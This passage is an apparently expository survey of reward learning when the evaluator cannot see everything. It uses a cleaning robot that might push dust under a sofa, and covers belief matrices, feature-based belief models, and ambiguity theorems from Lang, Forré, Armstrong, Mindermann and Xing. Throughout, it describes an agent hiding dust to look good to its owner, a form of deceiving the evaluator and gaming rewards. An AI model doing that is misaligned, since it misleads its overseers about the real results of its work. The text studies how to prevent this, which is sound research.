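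|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | Silent success: 0.9 | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | Silent success: 0.1 | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three of the four settings, while the face-value learner never did. In those three settings, the evaluator undervalued the best action, most of all stopping in the second row. The learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs had no reason to avoid looking bad, because it could correct for the evaluator's suspicion.

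The two NumPy results match the theory's predictions. The CUDA results are weaker evidence, because under the theory ambiguity remains in both settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to this ambiguity and consider the success in the second row lucky. In the CUDA example, the face-value answer fits the feedback, so even a learner with perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs has no reason to reject it. The training method determines which of the compatible functions the learner selects. The ten runs agreed, which shows that the method consistently favors some functions over others, but doesn't show that those functions are good choices.

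A learner can even do worse by allowing for the evaluator's beliefs than by taking the rewards at face value. Lang and colleagues give an example with three options, two of which look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the lookalikes are worth 1 each, the third option is worth 2, and the evaluator thinks the lookalikes equally likely. A learner that takes the rewards at face value infers the right values and picks the third option. A learner that knows the beliefs can infer only that the lookalikes average 1, so it might value them at 3 and −1 and pick the first, which is worth only 1.

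Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that favour safe return functions, or that act conservatively when several return functions fit. A prior can help. In the living room example, suppose the robot knows that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The rewards then limit the bin's utility to between 0.75 and 1, and the sofa's to between 0 and 1. If the robot considers every compatible pair equally likely, binning has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.875 ≈ 0.79 and pushing has one of 0.5, so the robot bins.

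Planning for the worst case is less sensible here than it was with the lava, because the robot would sometimes hide dust just to make the owner's suspicion accurate. Always binning the dust guarantees only 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Pushing it under the sofa on a random 18% of evenings guarantees 0.73. One bare floor in five then has dust under the sofa, as the owner suspects. All compatible return functions agree when the owner's beliefs are accurate, so each bare floor is worth 0.8 on average under every one of them.

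### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix needs a column for every possible state sequence, and nobody has beliefs that detailed about a complicated world. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what evaluators expect about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops such a version of the theory for evaluators who give numbers rather than comparisons.

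Each trajectory, or complete course of events, has a list of features, and the evaluator's values are weights on those features. Λ turns a list of weights into the return of every trajectory. E turns the same weights into the number the evaluator gives each observation, using the features that the evaluator expects on seeing it. V is the set of weights that the learner considers possible. Their Proposition 2.7 says that unlimited evaluations leave an ambiguity of

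Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Read from the inside out, the formula takes the changes in weights that alter none of the evaluator's numbers, keeps those that V allows, and maps them to the resulting changes in returns. A change that affects no trajectory's return becomes zero at the last step, so the result excludes uncertainty about the weights that makes no difference to returns. The formula has no added constant because the evaluator gives actual numbers. If the features are discounted counts of each state's occurrences and V allows any weights, the formula reduces to ker B ∩ im Γ.

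Theorem 2.11 shows that the ambiguity vanishes if the features the evaluator expects after each possible observation span the features of all possible trajectories. This means that every trajectory's features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the expected ones. The learner can then calculate a trajectory's return by combining the evaluator's numbers using the same multiples. If some trajectory's features lie outside the span, and any weights are possible, one can change the weights so that this trajectory's return changes but none of the evaluator's numbers do.

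In the living room, the two features are "no dust in sight" and "no dust in the room". The bin has features (1, 1), the sofa (1, 0) and the open floor (0, 0). An owner who sees a bare floor and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that dust is still in the room expects (1, 0.8). Neither (1, 1) nor (1, 0) is a multiple of (1, 0.8), so the robot can't infer how much the owner values the bin or the sofa. If the owner also expects (1, 0.25) when the sofa cover is crumpled, the robot can infer both values, because any pair of features can be written as a combination of the two beliefs. The bin's features are about 1.36 × (1, 0.8) − 0.36 × (1, 0.25), so the robot can calculate the bin's value by combining the owner's ratings in the same proportions. A "clean" owner, who values only "no dust in the room", gives ratings of 0.8 and 0.25, so the bin's value is 1.

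The robot can now also assign values to places the owner has never thought about, such as under a rug. But as with the plant pot, it will make mistakes if its list of features leaves out one that matters.

Restricting V can take the place of varied beliefs. If the robot knows that the owner puts no weight on dust merely being out of sight, it can infer from the single rating of 0.8 for (1, 0.8) that a dust-free room is worth 1. Without such a restriction, the owner's beliefs have to vary in the right way. An owner who is certain that a bare floor means a clean room expects (1, 1) whenever the floor is bare. However many ratings this owner gives, the robot learns only the sum of the two weights, not how the owner divides it between a room that looks clean and one that is clean.

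## What can be inferred when the evaluator's beliefs are unknown?

The robot could infer that dust in the bin was worth 9 to the owner and dust under the sofa 0 because it knew what the owner believed on seeing each picture. Suppose it sees the same mean rewards, 6 for a plain bare floor and 2.25 when the sofa cover is crumpled, but doesn't know the owner's beliefs. Then two very different owners could have given those rewards.

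| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of dust in the bin | 9 | 0 |
| Utility of dust under the sofa | 0 | 9 |
| Probability of the bin, plain bare floor | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the bin, crumpled cover | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Mean reward, plain bare floor | 6 | 6 |
| Mean reward, crumpled cover | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The second owner has odd tastes but not necessarily odd beliefs. They might think the robot brushes against the sofa on its way to the bin, and so take a crumpled cover as a sign that the dust went into the bin. The first owner wants the robot to use the bin and the second wants it to use the sofa, but the robot can't tell from the rewards which owner it works for.

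Many other utilities fit. For example, the bin could be worth 10 and the sofa 2 if the owner gives the bin a probability of 1/2 for the plain floor and 1/32 for the crumpled cover. Any two utilities fit as long as one is at least 6 and the other is at most 2.25. More kinds of picture don't solve the problem, because each one adds an equation and an unknown, the owner's belief on seeing it. With *k* pictures, the robot has *k* equations and *k* + 2 unknowns.

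Sampled rewards narrow this down. The first owner enters 9 on two thirds of the evenings with a plain bare floor and 0 on the rest, so the robot can rule out utilities of 10 and 2. But the second owner also enters 9 on two thirds of those evenings, since they think the dust is probably under the sofa and like it there. Somebody who likes the dust in the bin and expects it there gives the same rewards as somebody who likes it under the sofa and expects it there. When the robot knew the owner's beliefs, it could match the more frequent reward to the place the owner thought more probable. Now it can't tell which place that is.

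### Probability and value in choices

Decision theorists faced the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. The obvious method is to offer bets. The owner could choose between winning €10 if the dust is in the bin and winning €10 if it is under the sofa. When the floor is bare, the first owner in the table will bet on the bin and the second will bet on the sofa. The prizes at which the owner would switch bets then show how probable they think each place is.

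This works only if €10 is worth the same to the owner in both cases. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the classic derivation of probabilities from choices, assumes that the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which one receives it. Suppose the first owner would have to hire a cleaner if there were dust under the sofa, which would make extra money worth three times as much to them. A bet on the bin is worth 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67 and a bet on the sofa 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the owner bets on the sofa even though they think the bin is twice as likely. They would be indifferent between €15 on the bin and €10 on the sofa, from which a robot that makes Savage's assumption concludes that the owner gives the sofa a probability of 0.6. Since 9 is the more frequent reward for a bare floor, the robot also concludes that the sofa is the place worth 9.

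In general, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate because expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the utility of what happens there. If we double one state's probability relative to another's and halve all the utilities in that state, every choice between bets stays the same. Utilities that vary with the state in this way are called state-dependent.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the inferred probabilities can depend on which prize one treats as constant in value, so the problem is not just that money is a bad choice of prize. Their example uses two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. Suppose, with invented rates, that a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, and that somebody is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar always has the same value to them,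 they think the two rates equally likely. But they must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If a yen always has the same value to them, they give the first rate a probability of 0.6. Both accounts fit all their choices, so the choices don't show which currency has the constant value.

One solution is to ask about hypothetical situations with stipulated probabilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Vind and Schmeidler, 1983) derives both probabilities and state-dependent utilities from a person's choices, provided that their actual preferences are consistent with their preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. The robot could likewise ask the owner what reward they would enter if there were a 3/4 chance that the dust was in the bin. The first owner would enter 6.75 and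 the second 2.25.

The answer depends only on the owner's utilities and a probability the robot already knows, not on the owner's beliefs. Once the robot knows the utilities, it can infer the owner's beliefs from the actual rewards. This method requires the consistency assumption, which fails for an owner who says that hidden dust would bother them but wouldn't care about it in their own living room.

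### A duplicate of the living room

The agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* knows how its evaluator updates and samples, but it has to learn the evaluator's prior and utility function from the rewards. Even a very long history can't determine both, even if the evaluator behaves exactly as the agent expects. The argument below isn't in the post, but it follows from its definitions.

Suppose the robot's living room is one region on the agent's map of every computable world. Two identical living rooms with no path between them also form a computable world, so the map must contain at least one duplicate of the robot's room, with the same transition probabilities and the same pictures.

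One possible owner, A, believes in the actual room, and another, B, believes in the duplicate. The table shows what each thinks on an evening when the floor is bare.

| Where the dust is | A's probability | A's utility | B's probability | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin, actual room | 2/3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa, actual room | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Bin, duplicate room | 0 | 9 | 2/3 | 9 |
| Sofa, duplicate room | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

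Both owners would see the same actions and pictures. Every course of events in the actual room has a match in the duplicate that is equally probable given the robot's actions and produces the same pictures. So when A and B update on what they see, B always gives a course of events in the duplicate the same probability that A gives its match in the actual room. B also gives it the same utility that A gives its match. At every step, each possible reward is therefore as likely to come from B as from A, whatever the robot does.

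The agent considers only computable priors and utility functions, but this doesn't exclude B if A's are computable. A program can calculate B's prior by running the program for A's and swapping the room labels. It can calculate B's utilities for the duplicate in the same way and use any other computable rule for the actual room. If the agent gives nonzero initial probability to every combination of starting state, prior and utility function, it gives some to both owners.

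By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so an agent that starts out thinking A three times as likely as B will still think so after any number of evenings.

B's utilities for the actual room could be anything, because the argument never used them. The argument did assume that A gives the duplicate no probability, but this isn't necessary, because the map also contains an endless row of duplicates. If A spreads some probability over them, B can hold A's beliefs and values shifted along by one room, and B still gives the actual room no probability.

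How much harm this does depends on the robot's prior. If A and B are the only candidates, with odds of three to one in favour of A, using the bin is better by 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 on average, so the robot does what A wants. If B preferred the sofa by 40 instead of 9, the difference would be 6.75 − 10 = −3.25, and the robot would push dust under the sofa forever. But the robot considers a range of owners like B, who differ only in how they value the actual room. The rewards never change the odds among these owners, so the robot's average over their preferences stays the same as it was under the prior. If that average favours neither the bin nor the sofa, their preferences cancel out, and the robot does what A wants even though it never becomes sure that it is working for A.

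Designers could solve part of the problem by allowing only utility functions that treat exact duplicates alike. B would then have to value the actual room as A does, so it would no longer matter which of the duplicate rooms the owner believed in. However, the map also contains near-duplicates, including a room with an invisible coin that flips every evening and affects nothing. An owner who believed in that room and ignored the coin would enter the same rewards as A.

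The designers shouldn't treat all states that look alike as equivalent. Dust in the bin and dust under the sofa look the same to the camera, but a "clean" owner cares about the difference. The designers therefore have to decide which differences between states could matter to an evaluator, and they can't infer this from the rewards.

### Flawed reasoning and limited attention

So far, the owner has updated by Bayes' rule and entered rewards truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop such assumptions and consider a person whose reasoning could be flawed in any way. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Their agent knows exactly how the person behaves in every state and tries to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

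Their first theorem shows that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. The proof simply picks a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward function. If the robot watches the owner sweep dust into the bin every weekend, for instance, all of these explanations are possible:

- the owner likes sweeping for its own sake and never thinks ahead;
- the owner hates sweeping and always picks the worst action available;
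- the owner has no preferences and sweeps anyway.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these three, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that generates the behaviour alone. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations, so they are among the simplest that fit.

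A realistic explanation is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can influence how much that person is willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation takes a single character. Their results hold only for languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as changing the sign of a reward function.

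The most worrying alternative comes from reversing the sign of any reward function and pairing it with a planner that does the opposite of what the reversed function recommends. The behaviour stays the same, and the description is about as long. Studying the person in more environments resolves much of the ambiguity for people who act optimally, but it won't necessarily help here, because someone who always does what they like least can do so in every environment.

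This can lead to large losses. Suppose one hiding place is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot has no idea which is which. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, which is 1 less than the best choice and half of the largest possible loss of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that no policy can do better than this in general, because every policy loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function.

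The second owner in the first table is also the reverse of the first, but this owner updates sensibly and reports honestly. Assuming that people are roughly rational would rule out somebody who always chooses what they hate, but not somebody who expects the dust to be somewhere else. Unknown beliefs are therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking, even if the evaluator reasons perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or reward function that the learner can't get from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions.

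Attention creates a similar ambiguity in comparisons. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the evaluator prefers one option to another with log-odds

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after thinking carefully, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the first option. In the choice formula used earlier, β was the same for every comparison and there was no default. Here, both can vary. If an evaluator prefers one answer 52.5% of the time, the log-odds are 0.1. With β = 1 and no default, the answers differ in value by only 0.1. With β = 0.01, they differ by 10, and the evaluator has almost completely missed it.

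Xing proves that any list of values fits the data if the defaults are free to vary. Suppose the owner picks a bare floor over a dusty one with log-odds of 0.8. This fits an owner who prefers the dusty floor by 3 (Δ = −3), pays full attention (β = 1), and has a default of 3.8 towards the bare floor (η = 3.8), since 3.8 − 3 = 0.8. Even if only β, η and Δ are unknown, a learner who sees the same comparison repeated can estimate only the sum η + βΔ.

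Without defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which option is better, as long as the evaluator pays at least some attention. But a learner can still get the ranking wrong if it assumes that attention is constant. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. Under one of the paper's settings, evaluators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easiest to notice. The majority choice is right in every pair, but a learner that fits all three figures with a constant β ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margins over B and C.

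A learner could detect a problem in this case. If attention were constant and there were no defaults, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. The first two add up to 2.4 (0.4 plus 2), but the log-odds of A over C are 0.4. Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After filtering, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Giving each model a single score left at least 4.2% of the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise (*p* = 0.008).

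This is modest evidence for the theory. The votes combine different people and questions, which could cause the same inconsistency without any lapse of attention. The excess also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. And an inconsistency shows only that the simple model is wrong, not which comparisons received little attention.

Finding that out requires evidence besides the choices. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was greatest. Response times carried information about the size of that difference that was almost entirely missing from single choices.

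Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but these would help less with false beliefs. In the experiment, both bars were in plain view, but an owner who has never thought about the space under the sofa might approve a bare floor just as quickly whether or not there is dust under the sofa.

### An evaluator who is usually right

The robot can infer utilities from sampled rewards without knowing exactly what the owner believes, if the owner's beliefs are accurate enough. Suppose the robot can see where the dust is, and the owner always gives more than half of their probability to its actual location. In the long run, more than half of the rewards will then come from the owner imagining the dust in the right place, so the most frequent reward will be the utility of the true state.

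When the dust is in the bin and the floor looks plain, the first owner enters a reward of 9 two thirds of the time, so the robot learns that the bin is worth 9. When the dust is under the sofa and the cover is crumpled, the owner enters a reward of 0 three quarters of the time, so the robot learns that the sofa is worth 0. The second owner gives the bin a probability of only 1/3 when the floor looks plain, so the assumption rules that owner out.

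The robot doesn't need many evenings. If the owner's belief is 2/3, the less probable value will be in the majority 14% of the time after nine evenings and 4% after 25. If one entry in ten is a typing error, the owner's belief must be more than 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 to guarantee that the right value is in the majority.

With mean rewards, the robot can infer less from the same assumption. The assumption implies that the owner's probability for the bin is above 1/2 for the plain floor and below 1/2 for the crumpled cover. The reward falls from 6 to 2.25 as the bin becomes less likely, so the bin must be better than the sofa. But the robot can't tell whether the bin and the sofa are worth 9 and 0 or, for example, 8 and 1.

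The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the owner's belief depends on the picture. If dust in the bin and dust under the sofa produce the same picture, the owner can't assign each place a probability above one half. Suppose the robot learns to push dust under the sofa without crumpling the cover. The owner sees a bare floor, still thinks the dust is probably in the bin, and enters 9 most of the time. A robot that relies on the assumption would conclude that dust under the sofa is worth 9. The method works for states that the evaluator tends to recognise but gives wrong answers for states that look like better ones.

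The condition is even harder to apply to the agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, whose evaluator samples whole sequences of states. If an owner is 95% sure where each evening's dust went, independently of the other evenings, then after 14 evenings the owner assigns the correct sequence a probability of only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. The agent also gets only one draw from each belief, so it can't count frequencies. And no picture could make the owner more than half sure of being in the actual living room instead of a duplicate. The designers would have to treat duplicates as a single state for the condition to make sense.

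### Asking, showing and assuming

The simplest remedy is to ask the owner what they believe. If the owner answers that the dust is probably in the bin when the floor looks plain, that alone is enough to distinguish the two owners in the first table. If the owner gives probabilities for both pictures, the robot can use the method for known beliefs. Lang and colleagues point out that this method needs a complete specification of the evaluator's beliefs, and that beliefs can differ from person to person. A hundred evaluators would require either a hundred sets of answers or a model that predicts each person's beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest that such a model could be learned.

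Asking the owners can't settle the question about duplicate rooms. Owners A and B would both reply that the dust is probably in the bin, because B calls the bin in the duplicate room "the bin" and neither owner has a name for their own region of the agent's map.

Asking also assumes that the owner's answer describes the belief the owner held when giving the reward. An owner might enter 6 after a quick glance and then, when the robot asks, think harder and decide that the sofa is more likely. The robot would then combine a reward based on one belief with a probability taken from another.

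Another option is to show the owner where the dust went. If the robot turns on a camera under the sofa on a few evenings, an owner who trusts it becomes certain of the location, and the rewards show that the bin is worth 9 and the sofa 0. A reward of 6 for a bare floor with the camera off then implies that the owner assigns a probability of 2/3 to the dust being in the bin. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing such evaluations, which take more resources, with less demanding ones in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The camera checks would also settle any bets on where the dust is, but once the owner has seen the dust, it is easier to ask for a rating.

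If extra cameras aren't available, the owner could ask the robot where it put the dust. Lang and colleagues also mention this possibility, but note that it requires a way to find out what the AI system believes and translate it into concepts people use. The owner also has to believe the answer, or the reward will still reflect an unknown probability.

Different pictures can also help if the robot knows how strongly the owner takes each one as evidence, even if it doesn't know what the owner believed at first. If the robot knows only that a crumpled cover makes the owner more suspicious of the sofa, it can still infer that the owner prefers the bin, because the reward goes down when the cover is crumpled.

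To find the actual values from mean rewards, the robot needs a third picture. Suppose a slightly crooked cover brings a reward of 4.5, and the robot knows that, compared with a plain floor, the crooked cover halves the owner's odds in favour of the bin and a crumpled cover divides them by six. The reward is 1.5 lower for the crooked cover than for the plain floor, and 3.75 lower for the crumpled one, so the first drop is 0.4 times the second. This ratio would be about 0.47 if the odds for the plain floor were 1:1, and about 0.33 if they were 4:1. Only odds of 2:1 give 0.4. The robot can then calculate that the owner's probability for the bin is 2/3 with the plain floor, 1/2 with the crooked cover and 1/4 with the crumpled one, and that the bin is worth 9 and the sofa 0.

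This is an exception to the earlier count of equations and unknowns, because a new picture no longer adds an unknown. For the agent in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, though, a picture is evidence of different things in different regions. In some regions, a crumpled cover is a sign that the robot used the bin. Since the evaluator could believe in any region, the agent doesn't know whether the picture makes the evaluator more or less suspicious.

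The remaining approach is to assume that the agent and the evaluator have the same prior. This is very useful when the robot can see the dust and the owner can't, because the robot can work out what the owner should believe after each picture. That turns the problem into one with known beliefs, and the robot can still use its own knowledge of where the dust is.

When the robot and the owner see only the pictures, as in the post, and share a prior, inferring the utility function does not change how the robot acts. The two always have the same beliefs about the dust, so for any utility function, the expected utility that the robot calculates for an evening equals the owner's mean reward. A robot that maximises expected utility at the end of the task will therefore act exactly like one that maximises the expected final reward.

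One could instead assume that the evaluator's beliefs are accurate, so that if the owner gives the bin a probability of 2/3, the dust is in the bin for two thirds of plain bare floors. The robot can then estimate the owner's beliefs by counting where the dust went. But the robot's own behaviour determines that count. If it has pushed the dust under the sofa every evening without disturbing the cover, it will conclude that the owner knows this and enters 6 because dust under the sofa is worth 6, which is the same mistake a face-value learner makes. Lang and colleagues note that even a model of a rational evaluator must include the policy the evaluator expects the agent to follow. An owner who expects the robot to use the bin two times in three will enter 6 for a plain bare floor however often the dust is under the sofa.

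## How accurately must the evaluator's beliefs be modelled?

A robot that has asked its owner a few questions about hidden dust knows roughly what the owner believes, but it doesn't have an exact belief matrix. How much this imprecision matters depends on how strongly the owner's beliefs change with what the camera shows.

Suppose again that dust in the bin is worth 9 and dust under the sofa is worth 0. An attentive owner gives the bin a probability of 0.7 when the floor looks plain and 0.3 when the sofa cover is crumpled. Her mean rewards are therefore 6.3 and 2.7. An inattentive owner hardly notices the cover, so he gives the bin probabilities of 0.7 and 0.68, and his mean rewards are 6.3 and 6.12. The robot's model of each owner's beliefs is correct for the plain floor but overestimates the probability they give the bin when the cover is crumpled.

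| Robot's overestimate | Attentive owner: inferred bin and sofa | Inattentive owner: inferred bin and sofa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.07 and −0.16 | 11.7 and −6.3 |
| 0.03 | 9.22 and −0.51 | 0.9 and 18.9 |

The robot divides the difference in reward by the difference in belief to find how much better the bin is than the sofa. For the inattentive owner this is 0.18 / 0.02 = 9. If the robot thinks the difference in belief is only 0.01, it gets 18. It would then scratch the floor, which lowers the owner's utility by 10, to get the dust into the bin instead of leaving it under the sofa. If the robot underestimates the difference in belief by 0.03, it gets −0.01 and concludes that the sofa is better by 18.

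### A bound on the error

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. In their Theorem 5.4, the evaluator's true matrix is B but the learner uses B + Δ. The learner picks the return function G̃ whose predicted apparent values are as close as possible to the real ones, B·G. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

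‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1).

The size of a list, such as ‖G‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list. Y is the largest factor by which B stretches any return function that state values can produce. X is 1/*s*², where *s* is the smallest such factor.

X can make the bound enormous. Y is about 1 for both owners, but X is 6.25 for the attentive owner and about 2,860 for the inattentive one. If the bin's value rises by 3 and the sofa's falls by 7, neither owner's reward for a plain floor changes, since 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. For a crumpled cover, the attentive owner's reward falls by 4 and the inattentive owner's by only 0.2. The inattentive owner's two beliefs are nearly parallel, so this large change in values barely affects the rewards. If the beliefs were identical, it wouldn't affect the rewards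 at all, and the problem would be ambiguous.

The same bound limits the error in the value of every policy, including policies the agent adopts only after learning. The policy that looks best to the learner is therefore worse than the best policy by at most twice the bound.

The guarantee is very loose, though. For the attentive owner and an overestimate of 0.01, the bound is about 60, while the actual error has size 0.18. Lang and colleagues also give a simpler bound, about 1.6 here, for cases with as many observation sequences as state sequences. For the inattentive owner, an error of 0.01 is already too large for either bound to apply.

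The condition about ambiguity is also awkward to check, because the robot can inspect only its own model. Suppose the owner ignores the sofa cover completely and enters 6.3 either way, but the robot thinks the owner's beliefs are 0.7 and 0.68. The robot's equations have exactly one solution, in which the bin and the sofa are both worth 6.3. A face-value learner would give the same answer, and the robot cannot tell from its model that many others fit. A robot that knows how large its error could be can guard against this. If *s* for its own matrix is larger than the largest possible Δ, the true matrix leaves no ambiguity either.

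Lang and colleagues' experiments don't test the theorem, because they gave the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs.

### Values in the evaluator's own terms

Theorem 5.4 applies when the table has the right columns but wrong numbers. But the owner might not divide the world into the states the robot uses.

John Wentworth described a version of this difficulty in his 2020 forum post "The Pointers Problem". He argued that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world, which are things they infer but do not observe directly. An agent with a different model may have no corresponding variables. For instance, the owner thinks about whether the room is clean, while the robot might track the position of every dust particle. Cleanness is presumably some function of those positions, but nobody has written that function down.

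The problem is harder still if the owner's model is wrong. Suppose the owner believes, as many people did before germ theory, that musty rooms contain a harmful vapour called miasma, and rates them 1 lower for that reason. The robot's model includes mould spores and humidity but no miasma. It is then unclear whether the robot should remove the spores or whether there is nothing to remove.

Lang and Forré offer a partial answer. In their theory, where a belief is a list of expected features, the learner needs a model that *covers* the evaluator's, but it can use different features. A model covers the evaluator's if, for any weights the evaluator might put on their features, some weights on the learner's features give the same return for every course of events and the same rating for every observation.

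In the living room, the owner thinks in terms of "no dust in sight" and "no dust in the room". The robot has one feature for each place the dust could be, in the order bin, sofa, open floor. We can translate from the robot's features to the owner's with simple sums:

- "no dust in sight" = bin + sofa;
- "no dust in the room" = bin.

The translation must work for beliefs as well as for facts. If the robot represents the owner's belief on seeing a bare floor as (0.8, 0.2, 0), the translation gives (1, 0.8), which is what the owner expects. If the robot assumed that a bare floor convinced the owner that the dust was in the bin, it would use (1, 0, 0), and the translation would give (1, 1). The robot's model would then not cover the owner's, even though it describes the room perfectly.

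Lang and Forré's Theorem 3.5 generalizes this connection. If a linear translation turns the learner's features into the evaluator's for every course of events and every belief, the learner's model covers the evaluator's. The learner doesn't need to know the translation.

### When a covering model is good enough

By Theorem 3.2, a covering model can replace the true one as long as it is complete, meaning that the ratings leave no ambiguity in it. Every set of weights that fits the evaluator's ratings then gives the true return function.

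Because the model covers the true one, some set of weights reproduces both the ratings and the true returns. Any other weights that fit the ratings differ from these only by a change that doesn't affect the ratings. In a complete model, such a change doesn't affect the returns either, so the other weights also give the true returns.

With three features, the robot can work out a value for each of the three places if it has ratings for a plain bare floor, a bare floor with a crumpled cover, and a dusty floor. A "clean" owner whose beliefs in these cases are (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives ratings of 0.8, 0.25 and 0. The only solution is 1 for the bin and 0 for the other two places, and the robot finds it without representing the idea of a clean room.

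Choosing the features involves a trade-off between covering the owner's model and limiting ambiguity. A robot that records only whether dust is in sight can't cover the owner's model, because it has to give the bin and the sofa the same return. A robot that treats the left and right halves of the sofa as separate places still covers it, but has one more unknown value. If the owner always considers the two halves equally likely, the robot can learn only the average of their values from the ratings. By Theorem 3.2, a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

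Covering is also useless if the model is too hard to specify. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but one would already have to know the return function to say how much goodness each course of events contains.

The theory also doesn't settle how to treat miasma. It assumes that each of the evaluator's features has a definite strength in every actual course of events. Removing the spores is worth nothing if miasma has strength 0 everywhere, but up to 1 if "miasma" refers to the spores. The owner's ratings are the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide what the owner's concept refers to before the inference starts.

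The theorem also requires exact covering, so it gives no guarantee for a learner whose features only approximately translate into the evaluator's. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version, similar to Theorem 5.4, for future work.

### Symmetry in a small grid

Lang and Forré illustrate the trade-off with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand can move or press, and the true return is the number of times it presses while on the button's square. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they can see which column the hand is in but not which row. They also see whether the hand presses.

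The evaluator treats two states of the grid as the same if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. This reduces the 80 combinations of state and action (16 states times five actions) to 11. The learner knows in advance that only pressing can have value.

Suppose the learner uses all 80 combinations as features but requires symmetric situations to have equal weights. Its model then covers the evaluator's model and has only three unknown weights, for pressing when the hand is on the button, next to it, or diagonally across from it. One observation is possible only if the hand presses from the diagonal square, so its rating gives the diagonal weight. Another mixes diagonal presses with presses from a neighbouring square, so its rating then gives the neighbouring weight. A third observation gives the remaining weight and completes the model.

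If the learner drops the symmetry requirement, it has 16 unknown weights. Its model still covers the evaluator's but is no longer complete. For example, the learner could add 1 to the value of pressing in one situation and subtract 1 in its top-to-bottom mirror image. The ratings would stay the same, because the evaluator can't tell the two situations apart and considers them equally likely. But the agent can, so it might press next to the button because it thinks doing so in the top row has value.

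The inference here depends entirely on the symmetry assumption. The learner can't check that assumption from the ratings, because an evaluator who prefers one row could give the same ratings as one who doesn't.

### Using a foundation model

For realistic tasks, nobody could list the features by hand. Lang and Forré suggest taking them from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. Its features are its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The procedure has four steps:

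1. Give the model what the evaluator saw and record its activations.
2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's rating.
3. Give the model the full course of events and apply the same weights to its activations, which gives an estimate of the true return.
4. Train an agent to maximise that estimate.

This could work if the evaluator's concepts are linear functions of the activations. As evidence that many human concepts have this form, Lang and Forré cite work on sparse autoencoders, which map a model's activations to features that people can interpret. The model must also be very capable. For example, if the evaluator cares whether a proof is correct, the activations in the third step have to reflect whether it is.

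In the first step, however, the model should understand no more than the evaluator did. Otherwise it will attribute a high rating to a flaw that it detected but the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and suggest three ways to deal with it.

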